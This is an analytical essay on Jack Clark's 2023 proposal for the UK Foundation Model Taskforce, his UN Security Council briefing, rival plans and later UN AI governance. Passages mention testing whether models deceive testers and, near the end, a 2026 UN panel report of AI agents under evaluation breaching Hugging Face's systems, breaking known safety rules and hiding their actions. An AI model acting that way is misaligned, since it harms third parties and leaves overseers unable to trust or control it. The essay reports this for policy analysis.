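# Jack Clark's UN Security Council briefing and his writing before the Bletchley Park summit, July to November 2023

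## April to early July 2023: the UK's AI taskforce and Clark's proposal for it

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a newsletter on AI research and policy. He started out as a technology journalist and later ran policy at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Willison (2024) recalls that Clark was working there when OpenAI first trained GPT-2, an early language model. In a typical issue of the newsletter, Clark explains a few new papers, says why each matters and ends with a very short science fiction story. He was still writing it in 2026, when he published *Import AI 480*. Throughout the second half of 2023 he argued, in the newsletter and to larger audiences, that governments must learn to test AI systems for themselves.

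He had in mind foundation models, which are AI models that companies train on very large amounts of data and that people can use for many purposes. ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude all ran on such models. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the most capable level of its time. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Everyone else uses an API, a connection that lets them send prompts to the model without holding the weights. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how people could misuse it, or how it behaves. People disagree about how broadly to define the term. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) distinguishes a narrow sense, which covers tests of the model and its outputs, from a broad one that includes a deployed model's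 effects on users and society.

On 24 April 2023 the UK government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce that it had announced the month before (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*). The Taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, and was modelled on the taskforce that had secured the country's COVID-19 vaccines. Safety was one of its aims. Ministers also wanted "sovereign" national capability in foundation models, wider use of them in health care and teaching, and economic growth, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI*, took growth to be the main motive and said it was unclear what the government meant by "safety".

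On 18 June, the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth would be the Taskforce's chair. Hogarth, an investor, had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018 and had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The emphasis had shifted by June, and safety research was now a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global summit on AI safety that Britain would host later in the year. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to divest personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

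The idea of a national testing ground predated Clark's proposal. The AI Council, which advised ministers, had asked in *The UK Foundation Models Opportunity* for a way to assess foundation models before deployment, though it listed this alongside encouraging adoption and building up private industry. Clark's proposal put testing first.

### The essay of 5 July

Clark published *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* on his own site on 5 July 2023 and made it the lead item in his newsletter, *Import AI 334*. He told readers there that he normally wrote either high-level public pieces or detailed private memos, and that this essay was an experiment in being more opinionated and specific than most policy writing. He thought Britain had an unusual opportunity because it had excellent universities and the headquarters of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both main parties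 seemed to take AI seriously, and the country had a natural position between the United States and the European Union.

Clark advised the Taskforce to concentrate on evaluating frontier models. He ranked the possible work from P0 to P3, a kind of scale software teams use to decide what to fix first. P0 is work that must be done for anything else to be useful. P1 is high priority. P2 deserves some resources, although the Taskforce may have no special advantage at it, and P3 is nice to have.

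The only P0 item is the ability to put any prompt to any foundation model, through an API or by running the weights. Clark gave three uses for it. Officials could check what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind claimed about their own models. They could run widely circulating models, such as Meta's LLaMA, on their own machines to see whether these lent themselves to serious misuse. They could also do pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before a company releases it. Clark imagined the government agreeing to a launch only if its own experts could first examine the model for a particular misuse, for instance in biology or computer security. The Taskforce would arrange their access.

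Clark guessed that an API would be enough for about 90% of this work, and he preferred it because it was the simplest option. To run a large model from its weights, a team needs its own engineers and computing cluster, whereas with an API somebody else has already set the model up. He would use the weights only where no API existed, such as when a model leaks from a company.

Clark's 90% figure is a rule of thumb, and he offered no count to support it. It seems about right for questions that prompting can answer. It is less reliable for a model whose weights are in circulation, because anyone can retrain such a model and, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, test results do not predict what will happen once somebody has modified it. With an API, the company usually runs the model and can in principle read the prompts. This is a problem if the testers' questions draw on secret material,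 as Clark hoped some of their judgements would, but he did not discuss it.

P1 is to develop evaluations for misuse and alignment. On misuse, Clark wanted the Taskforce to favour testing for dangers that a government can judge better than a company can, for instance by checking a model's answers against classified information. He was less sure what to test for alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended. He suggested testing whether a model deceives its testers about what it knows, as an example that might prove wrong. He granted that this, and the worry about existential risk behind it, might sound like science fiction. But he argued that enough people were working on such problems for officials to assume the work was legitimate until proven otherwise, and that a government team would find out how real the problem was by attempting the tests.

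In the essay, Clark wrote that the tools for evaluating modern AI systems were bad. He compared evaluation to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which Sideshow Bob stands among rakes and every step brings one up into his face. The supporting software was poor or undocumented, the tests were easy to misuse, and new ones were hard and expensive to develop. Yet in hundreds of conversations he had met policymakers who assumed that good tests already existed for fairness, biological risk and alignment. He therefore thought a hard, disciplined effort by the Taskforce would be useful even if it struggled, because the rest of government would learn how little anyone could measure.

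This is sensible, but it is in tension with his other claim, that without evaluations there is almost no chance of a regulatory regime that holds developers to account. If the tests were as bad as he said, a regulator who relied on them in the next year or two would have had little reliable evidence, so his argument mainly supported starting work on them early.

### What he held back, and why

Four items share the rank of P2, and Clark gave each its own reason for not standing higher.

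He proposed studying AI's effects on society by gathering existing tests of social bias into one suite. Officials could then learn which tests worked, how commercial models compared with open ones, and whether lawmakers could turn any of the tests into a standard. Judging whether a test worked was not simple, since even BBQ, a set of questions that checks for stereotypes, had subtleties. He called this work incredibly important, but Stanford, the Partnership on AI, the company Hugging Face and several academic labs and think tanks already did it, and he could not see what special advantage the Taskforce had over them. He partly undercut his ranking by conceding that a team that spent its time finding harms in models would miss something if it never asked how those harms spread.

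He also wanted a "policy science" of evaluation, meaning knowledge of what makes a test reliable or misleading. Success in this depended almost entirely on P0 and P1, and outside scientists might develop that knowledge just as well if the Taskforce ran many tests and published them.

A report on the state of the field every six months would help officials keep up with AI, where text and image generators and coding assistants had come into wide use since 2020. It too would have competition, including from Clark, who co-chaired the AI Index, Stanford's regular survey of the field, and Hogarth, who had his State of AI report. Clark was also suspicious of such reports. He wrote that too many policy bodies spend too much time "producing paper", and that a landscape report can be Potemkin work, which feels like policy analysis to the people doing it but has little traceable effect.

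The remaining P2 item was ideas for regulation, which should come after the testing because people who can measure a property are better placed to write a rule about it. Clark worried that a small new body drafting regulations would make enemies elsewhere in government, and he did not know whether the Prime Minister would protect it.

Grants are the only item at P3. They are easy to hand out, and giving them feels like having an impact, but they can waste a lot of money. After its testing, the Taskforce might know where the gaps in the field were and could pay people to fill some of them.

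Clark based most of these judgements on what a government team can do that a university or a company cannot, though he didn't quite say so. A government team can see classified information and has no model to sell, and companies had just promised it access that few academics could get. These advantages favour hands-on testing over surveys and grants.

### Fifteen to twenty people

Clark was most specific about staff. He asked for three engineers to build the software for running models, two to set up and maintain the computing cluster, one to look after the suite of evaluations, five to ten researchers, engineers and subject experts to write new ones, one communications professional, two technical project managers, and one charismatic full-time leader. The total is 15 to 20 people, 11 to 16 of whom would work directly on the models and tests.

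Clark explicitly ruled out training models, because training costs far more and immediately draws a team into speculative, barely documented work. His proposed taskforce was therefore narrower than the one ministers had funded in April with talk of sovereign capability. He gave no budget, but even at £200,000 each, twenty people would cost £4 million a year, so the £100 million would have lasted a long time even after a large bill for computing. He wanted to rent that computing from the public cloud. The UK government had given the Taskforce a part in steering some £900 million of public money for a supercomputer and other research computing, but Clark thought government machines were slow-moving and poor.

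Clark deliberately emphasized technical skills. He wrote that government taskforces hire few technical people by default, and then either absorb the views of industry's engineers or produce documents too general to apply. He acknowledged that he might be overcorrecting. He also listed some political skills. The Taskforce would need good public messaging because he expected it to work largely by persuading companies and departments to tie evaluations to how they build AI or make policy. It would also need people who could handle lobbying, since he assumed companies would try to capture it.

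Clark did not weigh the drawback of setting up a new team outside the existing regulators. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells had already complained in *What's the rush* that money and practical power over AI were bypassing them. The regulators were short of resources, and the government's March 2023 white paper had left them to issue guidance on AI's risks and harms. A Taskforce of the kind Clark proposed would have produced facts they could use, but it would not have given them staff to read the results.

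### Capture and the "public option"

Clark ended by explaining why he had made the proposal. He considered regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules or the regulator to suit themselves, the default outcome for AI. He thought governments had only a short time to build state capacity, meaning their own staff, skills and equipment for the job. If they failed to do so in time, he expected a "quiet and dull transfer of power" to private companies over what might be the world's most important class of technology. This can happen without bribery, because officials who cannot test a model have to take its maker's word for what it can do, and people who supply all the facts have a large influence on the rules.

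As an alternative, Clark proposed what he called a "public option" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he admitted he might be naive. The phrase comes from American arguments over health care, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. Clark used it more loosely. He wanted the public, academics and governments to have more say in how companies deploy AI than they had in 2023, when a narrow set of companies made most of the decisions. He said he did not want state-run AI, which had drawbacks of its own. He left open how these groups would exercise their say and proposed only a first step, which was to help governments understand what frontier models can do and run credible third-party tests of them.

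Clark had helped found Anthropic, one of the companies that such a team would test. He wrote the essay in his own time, while on paternity leave, and warned readers twice that it might not match Anthropic's institutional views. It is fair to ask how far that separates his views from the company's. Parts of the plan would suit any AI company, such as API access for most purposes, a small team, and no legal power to order anything. Other parts would suit one less, because Clark named Anthropic among the companies whose claims officials should check for themselves and told those officials to expect manipulation by his own industry.

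### Rival proposals

Clark said he had made the plan specific so that people would disagree with it and write their own. The *2023 July "AI Evaluation" Digest*, a bulletin for researchers in that field, carried it in its first issue. The Taskforce received other advice within weeks, some of it broader. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations to the Taskforce and the government, aimed at strengthening the whole regulatory framework in the white paper.

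Conjecture, a London AI company, published a far more demanding plan, *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), on 21 July, three days after Clark briefed the UN Security Council. Andrea Miotti wrote it, according to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a forum post from that autumn. Miotti's largest idea was to move all research on powerful, autonomous AI out of private firms and into a highly secure facility with multinational backing and supervision, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. Hogarth had already floated a version of this, which he called the Island.

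Conjecture wanted the Taskforce to declare publicly that existing evaluations could not, on their own, certify any model as safe. A tester prompts a model in many ways and records its outputs. If a dangerous ability never appears, the model may lack it or the tester may not have found the right prompt, and the results look the same either way. Clark would probably have accepted that much, given the rakes he described.

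The sharper disagreement was about timing. Clark gave the example of a government testing a new model shortly before release. Conjecture argued that this was too late, because once a model is trained, someone can leak or steal it, and the company can use it internally or deploy it in another country. It wanted evaluators to test a model at intervals during training, and the Taskforce to be able to end the training if the model failed. For training that had not yet begun, Conjecture proposed two limits on the total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations of a computer. Above the lower limit, developers would face mandatory reporting and audits. Above the higher one, the law would forbid the training by default, until there was good evidence that people could predict and control the resulting system. Conjecture also asked for a bulletin every month or fortnight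 and a public dashboard like Britain's for COVID-19, which is close to what Clark feared would take up the team's time.

The argument about finished models is good, and Clark does not answer it in his essay. But Conjecture's plan required statutory powers to inspect companies and halt their work, and its shared laboratory required an agreement among states. In July 2023 the Taskforce had no such powers and hardly any technical staff. A few engineers could have started on Clark's list within weeks, using access that the companies had already promised.

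Siméon Campos, the founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, replied to Clark that there also needed to be a good way of knowing whether a system is safe enough to proceed. A test result can't settle that unless somebody has decided how much danger is acceptable and what evidence would show that a system stays below that level. In Clark's own example of pre-release testing, the government's experts might find that a new model helps with a dangerous task more than the previous model did but less than a human specialist would. Clark gave them no way to decide whether the launch should then go ahead. Conjecture's limits do set a threshold, and a company can tell in advance whether a training run will exceed it, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. Clark put regulatory ideas at P2, after the testing, which implied that measurement has to come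 before the standard. That order is reasonable for a science, but companies were not going to hold back their next models while the Taskforce worked through it.

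## 18 July 2023: the briefing to the UN Security Council

Thirteen days after publishing the essay, Clark put its main argument to the UN Security Council. Britain held the Council's rotating monthly presidency in July and used it to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the meeting was part of a wider British campaign that included the white paper in March and the safety summit planned for the autumn. Members had previously discussed AI only as a side issue within other topics, for instance at an informal meeting on emerging technologies that China, Kenya and Mexico organised in May 2021.

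In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Britain's ambassador to the UN, Barbara Woodward (2023), asked Council members to consider how they could promote safe AI, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could keep AI from making conflicts worse. She listed three briefers: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Clark, the only one from an AI company. James Cleverly, the British Foreign Secretary, chaired the meeting in New York, and Clark and Zeng spoke by video. The meeting lasted a little over two hours, and the Council took no decision.

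### The speech

Clark posted his prepared text in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* and said it differed from his spoken remarks by about 20 words. The UN's verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), differs from the prepared text by rather more than that. In the one difference that matters, the prepared text calls developing ways to test AI "the most useful thing we can work on", while the record calls it only "a useful thing". The Associated Press also reported him calling it the most useful thing, so the UN's editors probably weakened the line.

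Clark began with his conclusion that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He said governments should come together, build state capacity and make the development of powerful AI "a shared endeavour across all parts of society".

He then described how, ten years earlier, researchers at DeepMind had taught an AI system to play Pong and Space Invaders. By 2023, he said, people were using the same techniques to beat military pilots in simulated combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. He expected the progress to continue, with companies still directing it because they had the sophisticated computers, large pools of data and capital.

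Clark saw a threat to peace in AI systems' potential for misuse, their unpredictability, and the small number of firms that make them. A system that helps a scientist understand biology may also help someone build a biological weapon. To explain the unpredictability, Clark compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding the science of combustion. Users find purposes for a model that its makers never thought of, and a deployed model can show subtle faults that nobody noticed during development.

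Clark asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour rather than a specific technology. People can buy and sell this labour at the speed of a computer, and it gets cheaper and more capable over time. He said that only companies were developing it. He argued that anyone who can make a substitute for human work, or something that augments it, and sell it around the world will become more influential, and he urged the Council to be clear-eyed about the "immense political leverage" involved. He then asked who should have access to artificial experts, who should be able to sell them and which kinds should be allowed. He called these questions huge and did not answer them.

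Clark then asked why AI should not face the kind of rigorous evaluation and on-the-job testing that people who want to join the emergency services or the army go through. He was encouraged that the European Union, China, the United States and Britain all relied on testing in some form in their plans for AI. But he said there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier models for discrimination, misuse or safety. This made it hard for governments to write rules that held developers to account, and it gave companies an information advantage in dealing with governments. If governments did not invest in evaluation, he warned, they risked regulatory capture and "handing over the future to a narrow set of private-sector actors".

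### How far testing would share the work

The speech is persuasive mainly because it compares AI to labour. When AI is described as a technology, people tend to ask about its faults. Clark wanted diplomats to ask also who hires it out and who keeps the money, and describing it as labour raises those questions.

The analogy works less well for testing. An examiner can judge a paramedic on a sample of cases because people who handle those cases well usually handle similar ones well. Nobody had comparable grounds for expecting a model's test results to carry over to new situations, and Clark had just told the Council that some faults appear only after deployment. His mention of on-the-job testing points to a possible remedy, continuing to test models while people use them, but he didn't develop the idea.

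His proposal at the end also falls short of what he asked for at the start. A government that could test every frontier model perfectly would know what each model could do, and the companies would lose their information advantage. If the government also had the legal power, it could refuse a release or attach conditions to one, which would give it a real share in some decisions. But the same companies would still own the computers, choose what to build and sell the artificial labour, and by Clark's own account those sales bring political power. Good test results might even add to that power, since he expected reliable evaluation to let companies earn the world's trust.

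To make development itself a shared endeavour, governments would have to change who builds AI or who benefits from it. They could train models with public money, give universities and small firms computing power, tax or break up the largest developers, or pool research in an international laboratory, as Conjecture proposed three days later. Clark mentioned none of these to the Council. Evaluation provides accountability, but only a small part of the shared endeavour. He had been more careful in the July essay, where he called testing a first step.

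Clark also overstated the case for putting evaluation first. He said that any sensible approach to regulation will start with the ability to evaluate an AI system, and that any failed approach will start with "grand policy ideas" that lack supporting measurements. But some useful rules do not depend on measuring a model's abilities, such as requiring companies to report accidents or making them liable for damage. Guterres called the same morning for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and states could agree to that without first knowing how to evaluate a chatbot.

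Clark's worries about misuse and about concentration of power are also in tension, because distributing the strongest models widely would leave less power with a handful of companies but let more people misuse the models. Good tests could help a government judge which models are safe to distribute. The government would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for spreading power more widely, and Clark left that among his huge questions.

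### The preface and the headline

The short preface Clark added when he posted the speech is blunter than anything he said to the Council. He named two central issues for AI in this century: the safety of the technology, and the political power it creates, which was going to private companies. He wrote that many people who work on AI policy and safety rank safety above concentration of power, but he thought the two were linked. Even if someone fully solved safety, he argued, a failure to deal with the centralisation of power would make society so unstable that the success "may not mean much". He acknowledged that this position was somewhat controversial and promised to write more about it.

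The people he disagreed with have a good argument. If a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could kill everyone, it would do so no matter who owned it. A society can recover from an unfair distribution of power, though it may take generations, but extinction is permanent. Measures that spread AI more widely may also increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

But Clark was right that the problems are linked. In the narrow technical sense, a safe model reliably does what its operator intends. This makes it more useful to the operator, so progress on safety alone can increase the leverage of whoever holds the best models. Clark did not spell this out. In the preface, he stated his view about priorities more than he argued for it, and he did not explain how the instability would come about or why it would be bad enough to cancel the gain.

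The Associated Press report, which ClickOrlando ran as *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), opened by attributing to Clark the view that the few big companies leading the race "can't be trusted to guarantee the safety" of systems nobody yet understands. Neither version of the speech contains those words. Clark used the word "trust" once, when he said that companies could earn it through evaluation. He objected to letting companies develop AI "solely" among themselves, an objection that leaves them a large part in the work and would hold even if they were all honest. The headline is a fair guess at what follows from his remarks on accountability, but it presents an argument about who holds power as a judgment of the companies' character.

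### The answers in the chamber

Guterres welcomed calls from some states for a new UN body and offered three models for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for aviation, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarises research for governments. Guterres spoke of a "huge skills gap around AI" in governments, which is close to Clark's point about state capacity, but he wanted the new body to gather experts and make them available to everyone. That would suit the many countries that could not staff a taskforce themselves. As a first step, he was convening an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

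Yi Zeng's view of AI was hard to reconcile with Clark's, though he did not say so. Minutes after Clark had asked the Council to think of AI as a worker, Zeng told it that current systems, including generative AI, are information-processing tools with no real understanding. He objected to chatbots that say "I think", because there is no "I" in them, and said people should never trust such tools to replace human decisions. He also gave the gravest warning of the morning, that AI carried a risk of human extinction in the near term as well as the long term, because nobody had found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He said people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security, since experts would find it easier to agree than diplomats.

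Several members doubted that the Council should lead on AI. Zhang Jun of China supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN as a whole. He asked for equal access to AI for developing countries and accused unnamed developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs". Brazil's França Danese preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, and warned against treating a mostly civilian technology as a security matter. Ghana's delegate also wanted all UN members involved.

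Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy raised the strongest objections. He said that the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious" to his government, that the British paper contained no concrete argument linking AI to peace and security, and that a professional discussion of the risks would probably take years. He also opposed any supranational oversight body for AI. He had put the question to a chatbot and told the Council that its answer supported his view, but the reply he read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats that AI can pose.

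Members also disagreed about how much to regulate and how soon. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Gonçalves, thought states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk. Ecuador's ambassador wanted a legally binding framework without waiting for such evidence, because ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient". The United Arab Emirates' delegate, Sharaf, asked for common rules before it was too late but warned against overregulation, which he thought would hold back research in emerging countries. The American delegate, DeLaurentis, described voluntary domestic guidelines and a proposed declaration on military AI, and said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

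Hardly anyone took up Clark's proposal. Zhang came nearest when he called for evaluation over the entire life cycle of an AI system, so that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". Switzerland's ambassador credited Clark with making clear the need for a common framework among governments, businesses, civil society and researchers, but that was Clark's opening demand rather than his remedy. Polyanskiy sounded most like Clark on the concentration of power. He said that digital technologies were concentrating economic power in an ever smaller group of companies and elites, and that governments must stop lagging behind the private sector. Gonçalves's conditional treaty was perhaps the best argument anyone made that day for Clark's plan, because somebody has to be able to judge whether evidence of an existential risk is credible, and in July 2023 most of the people who could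 do so worked for the companies.

### The charge of self-interest

Clark, an executive of a leading AI company, was asking governments to build a system of tests for AI. The same Associated Press report included the usual objection from sceptics, that regulation could favour rich companies that had moved first because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Regulation could also favour the leading companies because they know most about testing, so officials may adopt the tests those companies already use and pass. An official pass is worth money to a firm that sells to cautious customers.

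The best-known version of this charge came two years later, about a different text. In October 2025 Clark shared on X a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it he compared AI systems to creatures in a dark bedroom that turn out to be real when the light comes on, and wrote that he was "deeply afraid". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) confirms that Sacks's post quoted Clark's.

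So Sacks accused Clark's company of what Clark had warned the Security Council about. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard and had supported California's law, SB 53, because Congress was too slow. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them "makes no sense for us".

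The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups but a weaker one to the charge of capture, because Amodei also said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. A company that helps to draft the law it must obey is shaping the rules, even if the rules are good and bind it more than its smaller rivals. Sacks could also point to Clark's speech, in which Clark wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". But Clark asked for disclosure, urging the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor for harm to mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. These demands would place some burden on Anthropic and would hardly keep competitors out of the market.

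Outsiders can't settle Clark's motives, but they can ask who would pay for what he proposed in 2023. If a government hires its own testers, taxpayers bear most of the cost, and a startup loses far less than if every developer had to buy an expensive audit. Public testers also make officials less dependent on the companies' word. The risk of regulatory capture returns if those testers get their methods, staff and access from the firms they test, and the Security Council speech contains no safeguard against that.

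### What the UN has built since

The UN acted through the General Assembly, as Brazil and Ghana had wanted. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, member states promised a scientific panel. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members from all regions and first met in March 2026. It published a preliminary report on 1 July. On the report's release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that AI capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The members also said that policymakers need evidence in order to act, but that by the time it is clear it may be too late. Clark's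 order of work faces the same dilemma. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. If he is right, the panel is overlooking who builds these systems, which was the subject of half of Clark's briefing.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said there that AI is too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). This was ordinary UN language by then, but participants agreed less on substance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that participants said very little in their statements about a forum that could keep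 AI from becoming a risk to peace or security, the subject of the 2023 meeting. They were also divided over human rights, and the most promising common ground was access to the technology.

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The paper examines an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concludes that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. It adds that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. These findings complicate the case Clark made at the UN, where he presented evaluation only as a way to find dangers. Testing a capable agent can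 itself be dangerous if the testers do not contain it, and an agent that hides its actions may also make the result unreliable.

Neither UN body tests models or inspects companies. Of the institutions Guterres named in 2023, the panel most resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and nothing yet resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency. He was still calling for a global governance mechanism when he opened the Dialogue. On 22 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will have to work towards common understandings on priorities, a task the first Dialogue left unfinished, according to the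 Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

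## Late July to October 2023: company promises, the Taskforce at work and Clark's newsletter

On 21 July, three days after Clark addressed the Security Council, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed voluntary commitments with the White House, public promises that no law enforces. The seven companies promised to test new models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and with one another. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than those already on the market.

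The promise about testing comes closest to what Clark wanted, but it lets the company choose the experts, decide what they may try and release the model whatever they find. The access that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain went further, because a government would do the testing. But when Sunak announced it on 12 June, he did not specify the terms, including how long before a release officials would see a model.

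On 26 July Anthropic, which Clark had helped found, set up the Frontier Model Forum with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The industry body would support safety research and work out best practices. Eight days earlier, Clark had told the Council that no best practices existed for testing frontier models. It was sensible for the four developers to write them because they had the most experience, but this could also leave governments dependent on industry for their testing methods.

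Clark discussed neither announcement in issues 335 to 338 of Import AI, which run to the end of August. He wrote instead about AI that companies give away and who gets to make such decisions.

### Llama 2, a poll and an adage

Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model on the day of the Security Council meeting. In *Import AI 335*, Clark called it easily the most capable model whose weights anyone could get, though weaker than GPT-4 and Claude 2. He compared the release to a change in the composition of the atmosphere, because it would affect everyone who uses the internet. He wrote that a company that releases a model's weights loses the controls it has over an API, and that people can then misuse both the model's existing abilities and any it gains from further training on any dataset. He added that a company with enough money and skill could alter the commons for everyone, and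 that "no one will (or can?) stop you".

Clark was still glad that Meta had given its model away, because the release would produce evidence about whether openness makes AI safer, as the company believed. The White House commitments would not have prevented the release. They covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so Meta could sign them three days later without changing anything about its model.

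In *Import AI 336* (14 August), Clark reported advice from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, on how federal agencies should oversee the AI they buy and fund. He said he kept returning, "with unnerving frequency", to the adage that you can't manage what you can't measure. The same issue covered a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the new AI Policy Institute. In the poll, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Clark concluded that the public was much more cautious than company leaders and many policymakers.

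The institute had been set up to advocate for AI policies as well as to study opinion, so its wording calls for some care. Its figures also show that distrust of companies doesn't always mean trust in government. About 82% of the voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, but only 56% supported a federal agency to do it.

### Why Clark was confused

A week later Clark opened *Import AI 337* with a list of things that confused him about AI. He wrote that people could look at the same basic information and come away with radically different ideas of what mattered and what to do. He blamed the pace of the technology, a fast-moving policy debate and the arrival of many newcomers.

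Clark first asked whether a few large developers or a much wider group should build AI. People who worry most about safety tend to want fewer developers, while those who worry about concentrated power, which he called "authoritarianism-with-a-friendly-face", want more. In July he had said the two worries were linked, but by August he was admitting that they can call for opposite policies.

The second question was whether safety had become an argument that the end justifies the means. Clark wrote that the more confident people are that catastrophe is near and likely, the more comfortable they become advocating very authoritarian controls, or even bombing data centres. This makes sense if their premises are right, but much less if they are wrong. Clark did think the danger was real. He had often seen AI systems behave in confusing ways that were hard to debug, and he considered the techniques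 for aligning and analysing them "juvenile" compared with their abilities. But when he thought through the extreme responses, he kept asking whether there were other ways to make AI safer "without making profound sacrifices on access or inclusivity".

Public testing of models is an obvious candidate, though he didn't mention it here. Testing restricts nobody until it finds something, but a government that finds a serious danger in a model must then either restrict access or accept the risk, which is the choice he hoped to avoid.

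Clark's third question concerned the assumption, common in proposals for governing AI, that only someone with a vast, finely tuned cluster of computers can train a frontier model, which makes such developers few and easy to find. He listed several lines of research that might undermine this assumption. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, so that it needs less memory and computing. LoRA reduces the computing needed to adapt an existing model by training only a small number of added weights. Other methods, such as SWARM Parallelism, spread training over different kinds of machines that may be far apart. Clark expected one dense cluster to remain more efficient, but thought nobody knew how far the alternatives could go.

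If they go far, limits on computing such as those Conjecture had proposed in July become hard to enforce. Clark's own plan would also suffer, though he did not point this out. The government testing he wanted is easiest in the kind of concentrated industry he objected to, because a team of twenty people can arrange access with three companies but not with three thousand developers, many of whom would not reply.

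Clark also wondered whether existing methods were good enough to produce very powerful systems or whether a new architecture might disrupt everyone's plans. He asked whether progress depends on eccentric people who ignore the consensus, in which case the wish for orderly development at the frontier might reflect political taste more than logic. And he asked how much permission developers need before they irrevocably change a society, given that social networks and ride-hailing companies had mostly not asked for it.

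Clark did not answer these questions. He wrote that AI now mattered so much that predicting how its development "should" go was dangerous, because most frightening things begin with a small group of people deciding how things should work. He was uneasy about being in such a group, but thought that silence was also a choice, like not voting. He recommended fear, humility and self-doubt to everyone with influence over AI, because people who think they are good can turn out to be agents of moral corruption. But he ended by insisting that "something must be done", because powerful systems were spreading with few controls, and he invited anyone equally confused to meet him for coffee.

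The essay's uncertainty is more compatible than it seems with Clark's advice seven weeks earlier, when he told the British government how many engineers to hire. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous AI is, or whether it should be centralised, has good reason to fund measurement first and to distrust plans that assume the answers. The essay is less useful to an official who has to make a decision that year.

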